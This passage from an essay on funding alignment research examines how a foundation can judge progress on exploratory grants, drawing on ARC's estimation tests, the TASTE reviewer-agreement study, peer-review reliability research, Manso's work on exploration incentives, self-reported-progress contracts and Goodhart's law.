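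ARC then set a test for its method: for any given amount of computing, it should estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling, which means running random inputs through the network and averaging the results. The method must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that its estimates can't rest on the assumption that unseen inputs behave like the ones already checked. If a network outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method that started with an estimate of zero, and found no explanation for the hundred 1s, would still give an estimate close to zero.

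Random sampling is a good baseline because it is simple, hard to beat and not designed by ARC. The test still leaves ARC some room to favour itself, because ARC chooses which networks to try and has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

In November 2025, ARC reported that it had an algorithm and a proof sketch for networks with random weights, and hoped to publish in the coming months. The paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, followed in May 2026. Its theorem covers the average over random weights as the layers become very wide.

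ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks of realistic size (four hidden layers of 256 neurons), the best algorithms beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had made little effort to optimise them for real hardware. Performance changed with width as the theory predicted, although ARC ran that check itself.

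This is a success on a test that ARC announced in advance, but the method relies on the weights being random, and the networks that matter for safety are trained. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much more difficult. If a funder initially gave ARC's programme a 20% chance of being sound, and thought that 90% of sound versions and 50% of unsound ones would have got this far, the result should raise its estimate to 31%.

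The test may have been more useful for guiding the research than for judging it. ARC had introduced the basic algorithm in 2022, and it credits the new goal with leading it to the details that made the algorithm accurate.

Progress on trained networks has been much slower. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC more or less understands one with 32 parameters, and its estimates for that model roughly match sampling. Despite substantial effort, it failed to fully understand another with 432 parameters. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate, and says that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

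The 432-parameter model would make a good next milestone. ARC has published it as an open challenge, anyone can run the comparison with sampling, and ARC would consider solving it a major breakthrough. ARC suggests averaging the error over many slightly altered copies of the model, which makes it hard for a method to pass by luck.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks that good explanations of neural networks very probably exist, but that there is less than a 50% chance of finding them with reasonable resources. He calls the work a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks there is a significant probability that, if it fails, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

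If that probability were 50%, a year without a clear failure would raise the 10% to 18%. A year with nothing to report would then be good news, whereas it would be bad news for a team that had promised a result. This holds only if ARC would recognise and report a failure, which is another reason to agree on the test in advance.

### Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis

In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $35,000. Four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score. The highlights of the fund's report describe the grant as support for "testing an empirical claim" (the natural abstraction hypothesis), while the list of grants describes it as support for developing tools to test the hypothesis. This difference would have mattered in a decision about renewal, because about six months into the project Wentworth had some of the tools but hadn't run any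 of the planned experiments.

He had begun with a method that worked for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and planned to extend it by treating small regions of more complex systems as roughly linear. This failed sooner than he expected. Chaos destroys most of the information in a system, and he realised that nobody can tell from small regions which information will survive.

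Wentworth then went back to theory and proved what he calls the Telephone Theorem, under which information travelling a long way is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. He had worked out the main idea earlier and dropped it as a dead end, then saw how to use it two and a half months later. A funder who reviewed the project during those months would have counted its best result as a failure. He also spent a couple of months generalising an older theorem and still wasn't sure how to apply it.

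At the end of the six months, Wentworth felt "very close" to his first big milestone, a program that could take a simulation of a system and output its natural abstractions. Four years later, *The Plan* (2025) still listed basic open problems, including how to represent abstractions and work out high-level laws from low-level details. He describes natural latents, the subject of his theorem with Lorell, as a major foothold. But his main focus has shifted to finding the next foothold, and he doesn't know what it will look like.

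He also says the problem of comparing what different neural networks learn from real-world data is still wide open. This is close to his third experiment, and other researchers may solve it before he does. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists related work by several groups, including a paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on whether different AI models come to represent the world in similar ways.

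For $35,000, this looks like a productive grant. It helped pay for a new theorem and a clear account of why one approach fails, and other people have since built on the ideas. But it provided very little evidence about the hypothesis itself, because the theorems are true whether or not people and AI systems share the same summaries of the world. A funder who renewed on this record would have been betting more on Wentworth than on natural abstraction. That can be a good bet, but further funding should then depend on completing one of the experiments by a fixed date.

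### Whether theory needs contact with experiment

Some critics think a funder can learn almost nothing useful from a theory until it has been tested against data. A commenter on *The Plan* complained that Wentworth had built a general theory from a few examples instead of studying many concrete cases and generalising slowly. The commenter, who hadn't followed the recent work closely, also thought progress looked slow given how close Wentworth had said he was.

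Resolution, which does theoretical research itself, takes a milder position. Its founders expect their proofs to be about toy versions of the problem, so experiments could always add confidence, even to a formal proof. They want to use theory and experiment to filter out false progress. They also note that no existing theory nonprofit has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier.

Others argue that requiring results from current models would exclude the work the field needs most. Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He expects that many of them would fail together, leaving months or years to find a replacement, and doubts that watching them fail would suggest one. A funder with this requirement would mostly support methods that work on current models, which are the ones he is worried about.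 Wentworth argues that engineering tends to work well where the theory is solid, and that trial and error is much less effective without theory to narrow the search.

The critics are right that theorems are weak evidence of progress. Theorists choose their own assumptions, so a capable team on an unsound line of research can prove theorems almost as often as one on a sound line. But Christiano and Wentworth both accept testing. ARC tests its methods on random networks, and Wentworth checks his mathematics against ordinary physical systems such as gases. A funder can accept tests like these without requiring results on a frontier model, as long as some possible outcome would count against the theory. The funder then has to judge how strongly success on a simple system suggests success on a complicated one, as with the 90% and 50% in the ARC example.

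Sometimes nobody can think of a test that would change the decision. The research may still be sound, but a gate is pointless, and the funder has to choose at the start between paying for the whole grant and declining it. For the corrigibility grant, the foundation should decline if a result would be worth less than $1.5 million to it. Otherwise, it can pay for both years up front and leave the team to work.

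## How reliably reviewers can judge alignment research

When a milestone has no test that an outsider can run, the foundation has to rely on opinion. It will probably send the corrigibility team's work to someone who knows the field and ask whether the line of research still looks sound. No one seems to have directly measured how often such reviewers are right about conceptual alignment research. The closest evidence is a study of how often safety researchers agree with each other about proposals for experiments.

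### The TASTE study

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, using human judgements for comparison. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred the questions behind them and then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. All were for experimental work that one or two people might do in about four months.

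Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers who were not in that discussion.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, overall agreement fell to 49%, but it was 68% for judgements that the researcher held with strong confidence, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. Discussion may have helped people mainly to recognise when they had good grounds for a view.

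The final benchmark contains only the clearest cases, in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers agree with 77% of the labels, though this could have been between 70% and 82% depending on which pairs they dropped. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. A stricter count, which includes only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% agreement.

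The best-performing AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and none of the others clearly beat chance. The models did poorly partly because they gave proposals too much credit for answering the question they had been shown, although they were instructed not to focus on this. A grant report might get the same undeserved credit for neatly following the funder's template.

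Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A low score shows only that a model disagrees with these researchers, who could be wrong. But a funder has no good reason yet to replace a reviewer's verdict with a model's.

### What 77% means for one reviewer

The accuracy implied by an agreement rate depends on how accurate the benchmark's labels are. If all the labels were correct, a typical reviewer would judge 77% of the pairs correctly. If instead the labeller and the reviewer are each right with probability q and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 77% agreement implies that q is 87%. A single reviewer is therefore probably right between 77% and 87% of the time on these clear cases. Under the same assumptions of equal accuracy and independent mistakes, the 53%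 agreement on unfiltered judgements implies an accuracy of 62%.

All of these figures are too high if researchers share the same mistaken views, because they would agree with each other and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about this kind of error.

The table applies the three levels of accuracy to the corrigibility grant at month eight, starting from a 20% belief. It uses the simple version of the example, in which a sound line delivers its $1.2 million result before the money runs out, and assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate about sound and unsound lines. The last column shows the most the foundation should pay for the review.

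| Reviewer is right | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no | Sound lines ended | Worth of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 63% | 4% | 13% | $113,000 |
| 77% | 46% | 7% | 23% | $77,000 |
| 62% | 29% | 13% | 38% | $23,000 |

If the reviewer is right less than about 56% of the time, the foundation does better to pay the second tranche without asking.

The bottom row is probably the best guide for conceptual work, because the other two rows come from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear. A reviewer at a gate also has to decide whether one line of research meets a standard, rather than choose between two proposals.

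A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The proposals were also only about 280 words long. A reviewer who spends a day reading eight months of notes should do better, but experience in other sciences suggests that more careful review can still be unreliable.

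### Grant review in other sciences

The best-known experiment is by Pier and colleagues (2018), who recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications and found that two scores for the same application were, on average, no closer than two scores for different applications. However, NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were judging applications that were all fairly good.

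Other studies find some agreement, though often not much. They usually report an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from reviewers or chance. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. It also quotes a literature review's conclusion that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

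The European Union's Marie Curie research grants are an exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the independent scores of the experts, usually three per proposal, and between those scores and the experts' consensus score. It suggests that strong proposals and stiff competition may partly explain this. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the NIH experiment, where the applications were also strong.

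Choosing reviewers differently may not make their judgments much more consistent. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they studied, including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, had small effects on agreement. A foundation that spends two months looking for the ideal corrigibility expert may therefore gain little in reliability, although experts could be more accurate even if they don't agree more.

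Some disagreement among reviewers is useful. The *Registered report protocol* for the Norwegian study points out that no reviewer knows a whole field and that reviewers bring different expertise. A logician might admire the corrigibility team's proof while an engineer doubts that any real system could meet its assumptions. The foundation needs to hear from both and would lose information by averaging their scores.

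### More reviewers, and better questions

Adding reviewers helps if their mistakes are independent. When scores have an intraclass correlation of r, the average score from k reviewers has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). At r = 0.2, that is 0.43 for three reviewers and 0.71 for ten. In the corrigibility example, if each reviewer is right 62% of the time, the majority would be right 68% of the time with three reviewers and 72% with five. The review would be worth about $23,000 with one reviewer, $44,000 with three and $58,000 with five. The extra fees would probably be much smaller than these gains, if the foundation can find the people.

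Those gains shrink if the reviewers share the same blind spots. In the TASTE study, averaging a strongly confident researcher's score with a partner's did not improve agreement (57%, compared with 59% for the researcher alone), while discussion raised it to 68%. Each figure rests on only 44 to 70 comparisons, so the differences could be due to chance. The Marie Curie study also cites research in which panel discussions reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. Panel members can persuade each other to agree, but that can't explain the TASTE result, because Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers outside the conversation.

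Baig and colleagues also used an AI model to classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. A short call between reviewers could resolve many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and those may last until someone runs the experiment. In 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. The foundation can settle some of those in advance by telling reviewers what it hopes to get from the grant.

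A funder can also ask reviewers narrower questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics, and had experts rate them. They argue that people can judge an argument in context more easily than the conclusion it bears on. For example, philosophers still disagree about utilitarianism, but both sides can recognise a strong objection to it. In one of the paper's examples, four raters gave a critique of an argument for approval voting overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1, although they disagreed about how strong it was on the specific point it attacked.

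That is a single example, and one person rated nearly every critique in the dataset, so it is not a good estimate of how much experts agree in general. Still, "Does this counterexample defeat the team's second definition?" is an easier question than "Is this line of research sound?" Someone at the foundation would then have to work out what the answers mean for the grant.

AI may be more useful for these narrower questions. When Cooper and colleagues had models rank critiques of the same text, the best model, GPT-5, had less than half the weighted error of random guessing. But models had written a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, so the ranking models may have relied partly on style.

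### When AI can produce the theorem

If the corrigibility team writes its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, the reviewer no longer has to look for gaps in the argument. That work used to take up much of a mathematical reviewer's time, but it was also the part of the review on which experts were most likely to agree. The reviewer still has to judge the definition and whether the formal statement matches what the team says it has proved.

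A correct theorem is also weaker evidence about the team than it used to be. Suppose that, without AI, 60% of sound research lines and 20% of unsound ones would produce a new theorem by month eight. A theorem would then raise the foundation's estimate of the probability that a line is sound from 20% to 43%. If AI tools raise those shares to 90% and 70%, the same theorem raises the estimate only to 24%. The absence of a theorem becomes stronger evidence against the line, lowering the estimate to 8% instead of 11%.

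Good writing has also become weaker evidence of careful thought. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with human papers in four areas of computer science. In blinded review, experts found that the proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success. Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the Anthropic fellowship without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Two proposals, which the researchers had picked from a batch of 40, are very little evidence, but they show that a person can get a respectable-looking proposal without thinking hard about the problem.

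Reviewers should be equally cautious about a polished report on finished work. If the corrigibility team uses AI to draft its report, the reviewer should ask for the proof files and failed attempts as well as the summary.

The foundation could also give the team's original proposal to a current AI model and let it work for a few days. If the model produces a comparable theorem, the team's theorem is little evidence of what the grant has added. If the model proves only trivial results, or keeps choosing definitions that the team has already shown to be useless, the team has probably contributed something that was hard to get elsewhere. An hour's conversation with the researchers about why they dropped each definition would also help, because they would find it harder to delegate that to AI.

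### Whether reviewers need only spot large differences

A defender of expert review could argue that the foundation only has to tell very promising work from work that is going nowhere. The TASTE results give this some support. Among strongly confident judgements after discussion, agreement on proposals for the same question rose from 68% to 83% when the scores were at least two points apart, although the higher figure comes from only 18 comparisons. For proposals answering different questions, agreement rose from 64% to 79%.

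But a reviewer may see a large difference between proposals where there is none. When researchers were less confident, or had not yet discussed the proposals, agreement was little or no higher for a two-point gap in scores, and stayed between 45% and 59%. Large gaps may also be uncommon, since 72% of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on top-scoring ones. Part of that gap may exist simply because reviewers reject most applications. If they scored at random and put only a fifth of applications above the line, a second reviewer would still agree with 80% of the first one's rejections. A grant that has reached a gate has already been selected once, so the foundation is more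 likely to be judging the kind of work on which reviewers disagree.

A large difference in value between two lines of research may not make it easier for reviewers to tell them apart. In the corrigibility grant, a sound line is worth $1.2 million and an unsound one is worth nothing, but at month eight both might consist of a few lemmas and some abandoned definitions. Reviewers can probably identify a team that has done no work or misunderstood the problem. The foundation should use them for that, and be wary of a confident verdict on two competent teams.

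### Whether to judge the researchers instead

The foundation could instead look at what the two researchers have achieved over their careers. A record contains many results, so errors in judging each one partly cancel out. If a single result has a reliability of 0.2, the formula for averaging reviewers gives eight results a combined reliability of 0.67, provided the errors are independent. Older records also have the advantage of dating from before AI made papers easy to produce.

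In conceptual alignment research, a researcher's track record consists largely of earlier theorems and definitions whose value is also in dispute. If the same community admired all of them for the same mistaken reason, a long record is no better evidence than a short one. New researchers have little record to judge, so a funder who relied on records would seldom give them a second grant.

Reviewers also risk counting the researchers' record twice. The foundation already took it into account when it estimated a 20% chance that the line of research was sound. At month eight, the new information is in the work they have done on the grant. A strong record is a better reason to fund the same people on a different question if this one fails.

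A track record bears directly on a continuation decision if it shows how the researchers behaved when earlier projects went badly. If they have told a funder that an idea had failed while there was still money left, the foundation can give more weight to their view that the current project deserves another sixteen months.

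## How deadlines and the threat of losing funding change the research

The foundation's assessment of the corrigibility line can affect what the team chooses to work on, but the foundation has so far not taken this into account. The two researchers know that a review is coming in month eight. They can try a new definition that will probably fail, or extend somebody else's published definition and be fairly sure of a paper. If they are afraid of losing the grant, they have a good reason to extend the published definition.

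### Why exploration needs tolerance of early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this choice. An agent, here the team, works for two periods. The funder sees whether each period ends in success or failure, but not what the agent did. In each period, the agent can use a known method, try a new one or do nothing. The new method is at first less likely to succeed than the known one, but after one success it becomes the more likely of the two.

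Suppose a period is a year and the known method produces a result 60% of the time. The new method has a 50% chance of working every time and a 50% chance of never working. A team that sticks to the known method expects 1.2 results over two years. A team that starts with the new method, and goes back to the known one if it fails, expects 1.3. The foundation should therefore want the team to explore, even though exploring is more likely to leave the team with no result after the first year.

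Exploring is also harder work. Suppose the team needs at least $10,000 to make a year with the known method worth the effort, and at least $12,000 for a year with the new one. Suppose too that an idle team never produces a result. If the foundation pays the same bonus for every result, it has to offer $30,000 before the team will explore. With Manso's best contract, the foundation can get the team to explore for much less.

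| First year, then second year | Same bonus for every result | Manso's best contract |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| Failure, success | $30,000 | $16,700 |
| Success, failure | $30,000 | nothing |
| Failure, failure | nothing | nothing |
| Average cost to the foundation | $39,000 | $23,000 |

The best contract pays nothing for a first-year success on its own, because the known method is more likely than exploration to produce one. Two successes in a row are better evidence that the team explored, so they earn the most. A team that fails and recovers earns more than one that succeeds and then fails.

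The funder should pay a team for an early failure when the new method takes much more effort and failing early is stronger evidence that the team explored than two successes would be. But an idle team also fails, so the funder has to offer a large reward for later success too.

Researchers seldom get bonuses for their results. Their main reward is the next grant, so in practice, under Manso's contract, a team would keep its funding after an early failure, and a larger grant would depend on what it had achieved by the end of the current one.

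The foundation also has to make this promise at the start and keep it. Manso proves that a series of short contracts can't do as well as one long contract and sometimes, as in the example above, can't produce any exploration at all. A foundation that can promise only one year at a time has to reward either first-year success, which favours the known method, or first-year failure, which favours doing nothing.

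Manso concludes that threatening to end funding after a failure discourages both idleness and trying new things. The threat helps if the team would otherwise do little work, but makes things worse if the team would otherwise write safe papers. In that case, the funder may do best to commit to continuing even when it would later prefer to stop.

Two people who chose to work on corrigibility are probably more tempted by low-risk papers than by idleness. Suppose the foundation renews any team that has a result after a year, and the team has a 60% chance of renewal if it uses a known method and a 50% chance if it explores a new one. If AI raised the known method's success rate to 90% and did nothing for the new one, exploring would lower the team's chance of renewal by 40 percentage points instead of 10.

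A team told that failure is welcome may still avoid it. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for testing new services and gave the people running them a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the tests failed. The team's leader said they were still trying to win over the rest of the bank and feared that too many failures would count against them.

### The lemonade stand experiment

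*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location and the lemonade's recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling strong green lemonade at a high price in the business district, and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The most profitable strategy was to sell sweet pink lemonade at a low price near the school. Participants who moved near the school had to change several other things before they made as much profit as the manager had.

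Ederer and Manso paid five groups, with 293 people in total, in different ways.

| Pay | Choices away from the business district, first half | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of second-half profits only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but dismissed at halfway if profits were low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a payment on dismissal | 59% | 65% |

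The group that earned nothing in the first half did best, and had higher average profits than the fixed-wage and profit-sharing groups. Adding the threat of dismissal removed nearly all of the benefit. A payment of $2.50 on dismissal seems to have restored some of it, but this is less certain because the last column leaves out the people who were dismissed. When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's choice of location right after the first half, the threat still did harm, but the payment's apparent effect could have been due to chance.

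Fixed wages removed the risk of exploring but gave people no reason to explore well. Only 55% of the people on fixed wages kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who would share the later profits.

People who disliked risk were especially unlikely to find the school when they faced dismissal. Two researchers with no other income may well react the same way.

The threat also did harm partly because Ederer and Manso set the required profit at a level participants could reach without leaving the business district. They stress that their prediction depended on this. A foundation that asks for a paper by month eight sets the same kind of requirement. If it asked instead for a written account of three definitions and why each one failed, the team would have to explore to meet it.

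The experiment is weak evidence about how large these effects would be in research. It took about an hour, participants saw their profits after every period, and there was always a better location to find. The corrigibility team may wait years for a clear signal, and the foundation estimates an 80% chance that there is nothing for it to find.

Huang, Jiang and Li (2026) registered *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, which would repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the US. Only the Chinese part includes the threat of dismissal. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026.

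### Howard Hughes investigators

There is also evidence from working scientists. In the 1990s, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appointed biomedical researchers for five years at a time and let them change projects as they liked. It was lenient at the first review and gave anyone it didn't renew two years of reduced support. Most of their peers depended on project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which usually lasted three to five years and stopped if NIH turned down the renewal.

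Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared the two systems. Because HHMI appoints people who are already outstanding, they compared its investigators with winners of prestigious early-career prizes rather than with the average NIH grantee. They used each scientist's record to estimate the chance that HHMI would appoint them, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI investigators. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

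HHMI investigators went on to publish 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any of the scientist's own earlier work. Their research topics changed too, in ways that suggest they were exploring new questions.

An alternative explanation is that HHMI is good at spotting people who are about to do great work. Its reviewers see research plans and recommendations, so two scientists with matching publication records may not be equally promising. Azoulay and colleagues think the flops count against this explanation, because a scientist who was simply getting better should not have more flops.

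The increase in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it looks. A group that publishes 39% more papers and 35% more flops has almost the same share of flops as before, so most of the increase could have come from writing more papers. There is still some sign that the group took more risks, because that share would probably have fallen if its members had only been getting better.

HHMI also differs from NIH in other ways, including the amount of money, the freedom to change direction and the quality of the feedback. The comparison is evidence for the combination of these features with longer terms, but it doesn't isolate the effect of longer terms. HHMI also chooses scientists with strong records, while the corrigibility team may have almost no record.

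### A contract that relies on the team's own reports

A patient funder still has to decide what to do when a team reports progress that nobody else can verify. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, work out the best contract for a project with two steps. Only the team knows when it has completed the first step, but everyone can see when it completes the second. The team can also secretly spend the money on something it would rather do. For the corrigibility grant, the first step might be a definition that works and the second a theorem about it that a computer can check.

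A single final deadline works badly here. Suppose a team must produce a definition and then complete a second step, and each takes six months on average. A team that still needs both has a 26% chance of finishing if it has six months left, 9% with three months and about 1% with one. At some point it will stop trying and use the remaining money for something else. The foundation can't solve this by ending grants to teams without a definition, because those teams would then claim to have one.

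Green and Taylor's solution has three parts:

- **Soft deadline.** The foundation guarantees funding up to a certain date and doesn't ask for any reports before then. If the team finishes early, it earns a reward, and the sooner it finishes, the larger the reward.
- **Hard deadline.** On that date, the foundation asks whether the team has completed the first step. If it says yes, it gets a short, fixed period to complete the second, with a reward only if it succeeds.
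- **Probation.** If it says no, the funding continues, but the foundation may end it at any moment, with the same probability each month. If the team reports a breakthrough during probation, it moves to the same short, fixed period.

Suppose the finished theorem is worth $1.2 million, the work costs $150,000 a year, and the team would get a full dollar's worth of benefit from each dollar it diverted. Under Green and Taylor's equations, the soft deadline is then about 17 months, and a team that reports progress gets another seven and a half months. During probation, the grant has about a one in eight chance of ending each month. Of 100 such grants for sound lines of research, 77 would be complete by the soft deadline, 17 would have a definition but no theorem, and six would go on probation.

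A team with no definition gains nothing by lying. If it claims to have one, it gets seven and a half months of money to divert and then loses the grant, with little chance of completing both steps in time. If it admits that it has none, its probation lasts seven and a half months on average, unless it makes progress first. Green and Taylor set the probability of probation ending so that the two options are worth the same to the team. A team that has a definition prefers the fixed period because it has a 71% chance of proving the theorem in that time, whereas probation could end next month.

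The lottery also keeps the team working, because its prospects on probation are the same every month. Under a fixed deadline, a team that needs two breakthroughs has less and less reason to try as the date approaches.

Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly ends grants at random, although they note that many are vague about what happens to late projects. A foundation could secretly draw a random end date at the start of probation and leave it with someone outside the programme, but it would then have to stick to that date. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study a similar contract in which projects can suffer setbacks, and find that a sponsor who can't commit to ending projects at random gives the contractor more time instead.

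In this model, progress reports add nothing before the soft deadline. After it, requiring a little paperwork helps because having to write a formal report makes lying less attractive to every team without progress, while most teams finish early enough to avoid writing one.

A funder might still want regular deadlines to stop people procrastinating, but the evidence that they help is mixed. In a 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, people who had to meet evenly spaced deadlines did better work. In a repeat of the study, *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025), changing the deadlines made almost no difference to performance.

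### When nobody can verify the final result

Green and Taylor's contract depends on a final result that everyone recognises. If the foundation can't tell a valuable theorem from an empty one, a team with no good definition can pick an easy definition, prove something about it and collect the reward. A team with a good definition then has no advantage under the short deadline, so the foundation can't use a team's choice of that deadline to judge whether the team has a good definition.

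Since the computer checks only the proof, the foundation would need a different final step, such as an outside group using the definition to predict how a system will behave. If nobody can think of such a step, the foundation shouldn't use this contract.

Green and Taylor also assume in their contract that everyone knows the project will succeed eventually, so that they can study progress reports separately from doubts about the project. For exploratory grants, most of the problem is doubt about whether the project can succeed at all. If the corrigibility line started with a 20% chance of being sound, a truthful report of no progress at 17 months would lower that to about 1.5%, and the foundation would want to end the grant immediately rather than put it on probation.

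The team can work this out too, so it will say that it has a definition. If every unfinished team says so, the answer gives the foundation no useful information, and the chance that the line of research is sound is between 5% and 6%. Paying for the last seven and a half months would cost about $94,000, for an expected benefit of about $41,000. The foundation would do better to end the grant without asking, even though some of the teams it cut off would have been telling the truth.

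### When patience helps and when it shelters drift

A guaranteed grant is most attractive when the review it replaces would have been poor. In the earlier example, a review by one person who is right 62% of the time was worth about $23,000 to the foundation. If the foundation commits to both years instead, each percentage point added to the chance of a $1.2 million result is worth $12,000. The guarantee therefore makes up for the lost review if it leads the team to attempt something with a 22% chance of success instead of 20%. If the reviewer were right 87% of the time, the guarantee would have to raise the chance to about 29%.

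The lemonade experiment makes a two-point gain seem easy, but only for a team that has a promising risk to take and would otherwise avoid it. If a team would have done the same work anyway, guaranteed funding gives it only security, and the foundation loses its chance to end the grant.

The foundation should also be patient with researchers without expecting them to stick with a failing method. In the two-year example, the team that explored did better partly because it returned to the known method after a failed first year. If it had kept trying the new method, it would have averaged 1.0 results instead of 1.3, fewer than if it had never explored. A grant that guarantees two years of salary but ties the team to its original proposal encourages the team to keep going after the method has failed. The foundation should let researchers change the question without asking permission, provided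 they write down why they gave up on the old one.

Teams also need to know when a method has failed. Manso shows that if the funder can judge early results better than the team can, it has to share its judgement, because otherwise the team can't know when to switch methods. If the foundation's reviewers find a serious flaw in a definition in month four, they should tell the team that week, without threatening the grant.

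A long grant with nothing at stake at the end is closer to the fixed wage in the experiment, under which many people explored carelessly. The foundation can avoid this by guaranteeing the first two years and making a third depend on what the team has found, including well-documented dead ends. A team that is already certain whether it will be renewed has little reason to care about that decision.

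The researchers will often be the first to know that their line of research has failed, and the foundation can reduce what they lose by saying so. Green and Taylor note that a funder can get an honest answer by paying a team that admits it has made no progress as much as the team would have gained by staying quiet. A smaller payment might be enough for people who would rather work on something promising. If the corrigibility team reports in month ten that its approach can't work, the foundation could offer a tie-off grant of $50,000, or four months' funding. The foundation would keep the other $125,000, and the researchers would have time to find a better question.

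## How milestone criteria get gamed

Suppose the foundation promises the corrigibility team its second tranche if the team has two computer-checked theorems by month eight. The team will probably produce them, by picking an easy definition if necessary, but it may not understand corrigibility any better.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon [them] for control purposes". People more often say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) thinks the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem first. Campbell also warned that using an indicator to make decisions tends to corrupt the activity it is meant to monitor. A bad milestone can therefore mislead the foundation and make the research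 worse.

### Four ways a measure fails at a gate

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial form requires someone whose aims differ from the funder's.

Regressional failure happens when a foundation selects projects using a noisy score. Suppose reviewers score alignment projects out of 100, the average is 50, and the scores have a reliability of 0.4, so 40% of their variation reflects real differences in quality. One project scores 70, which is 20 points above average. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, the foundation should expect the project's true quality to be only 0.4 × 20 = 8 points above average, or 58, and the other 12 points are probably luck.

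This correction doesn't change the ranking if all the scores are equally reliable. But suppose an experimental project scores 65 in a group with the same average and a reliability of 0.8. Its expected quality is 62, which is higher than the theoretical project's, even though the theoretical project scored 70.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since a funder can "just use Bayes". That correction can go badly wrong if very large errors are more common than the funder assumes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, quality can fall as scores rise among the top scorers.

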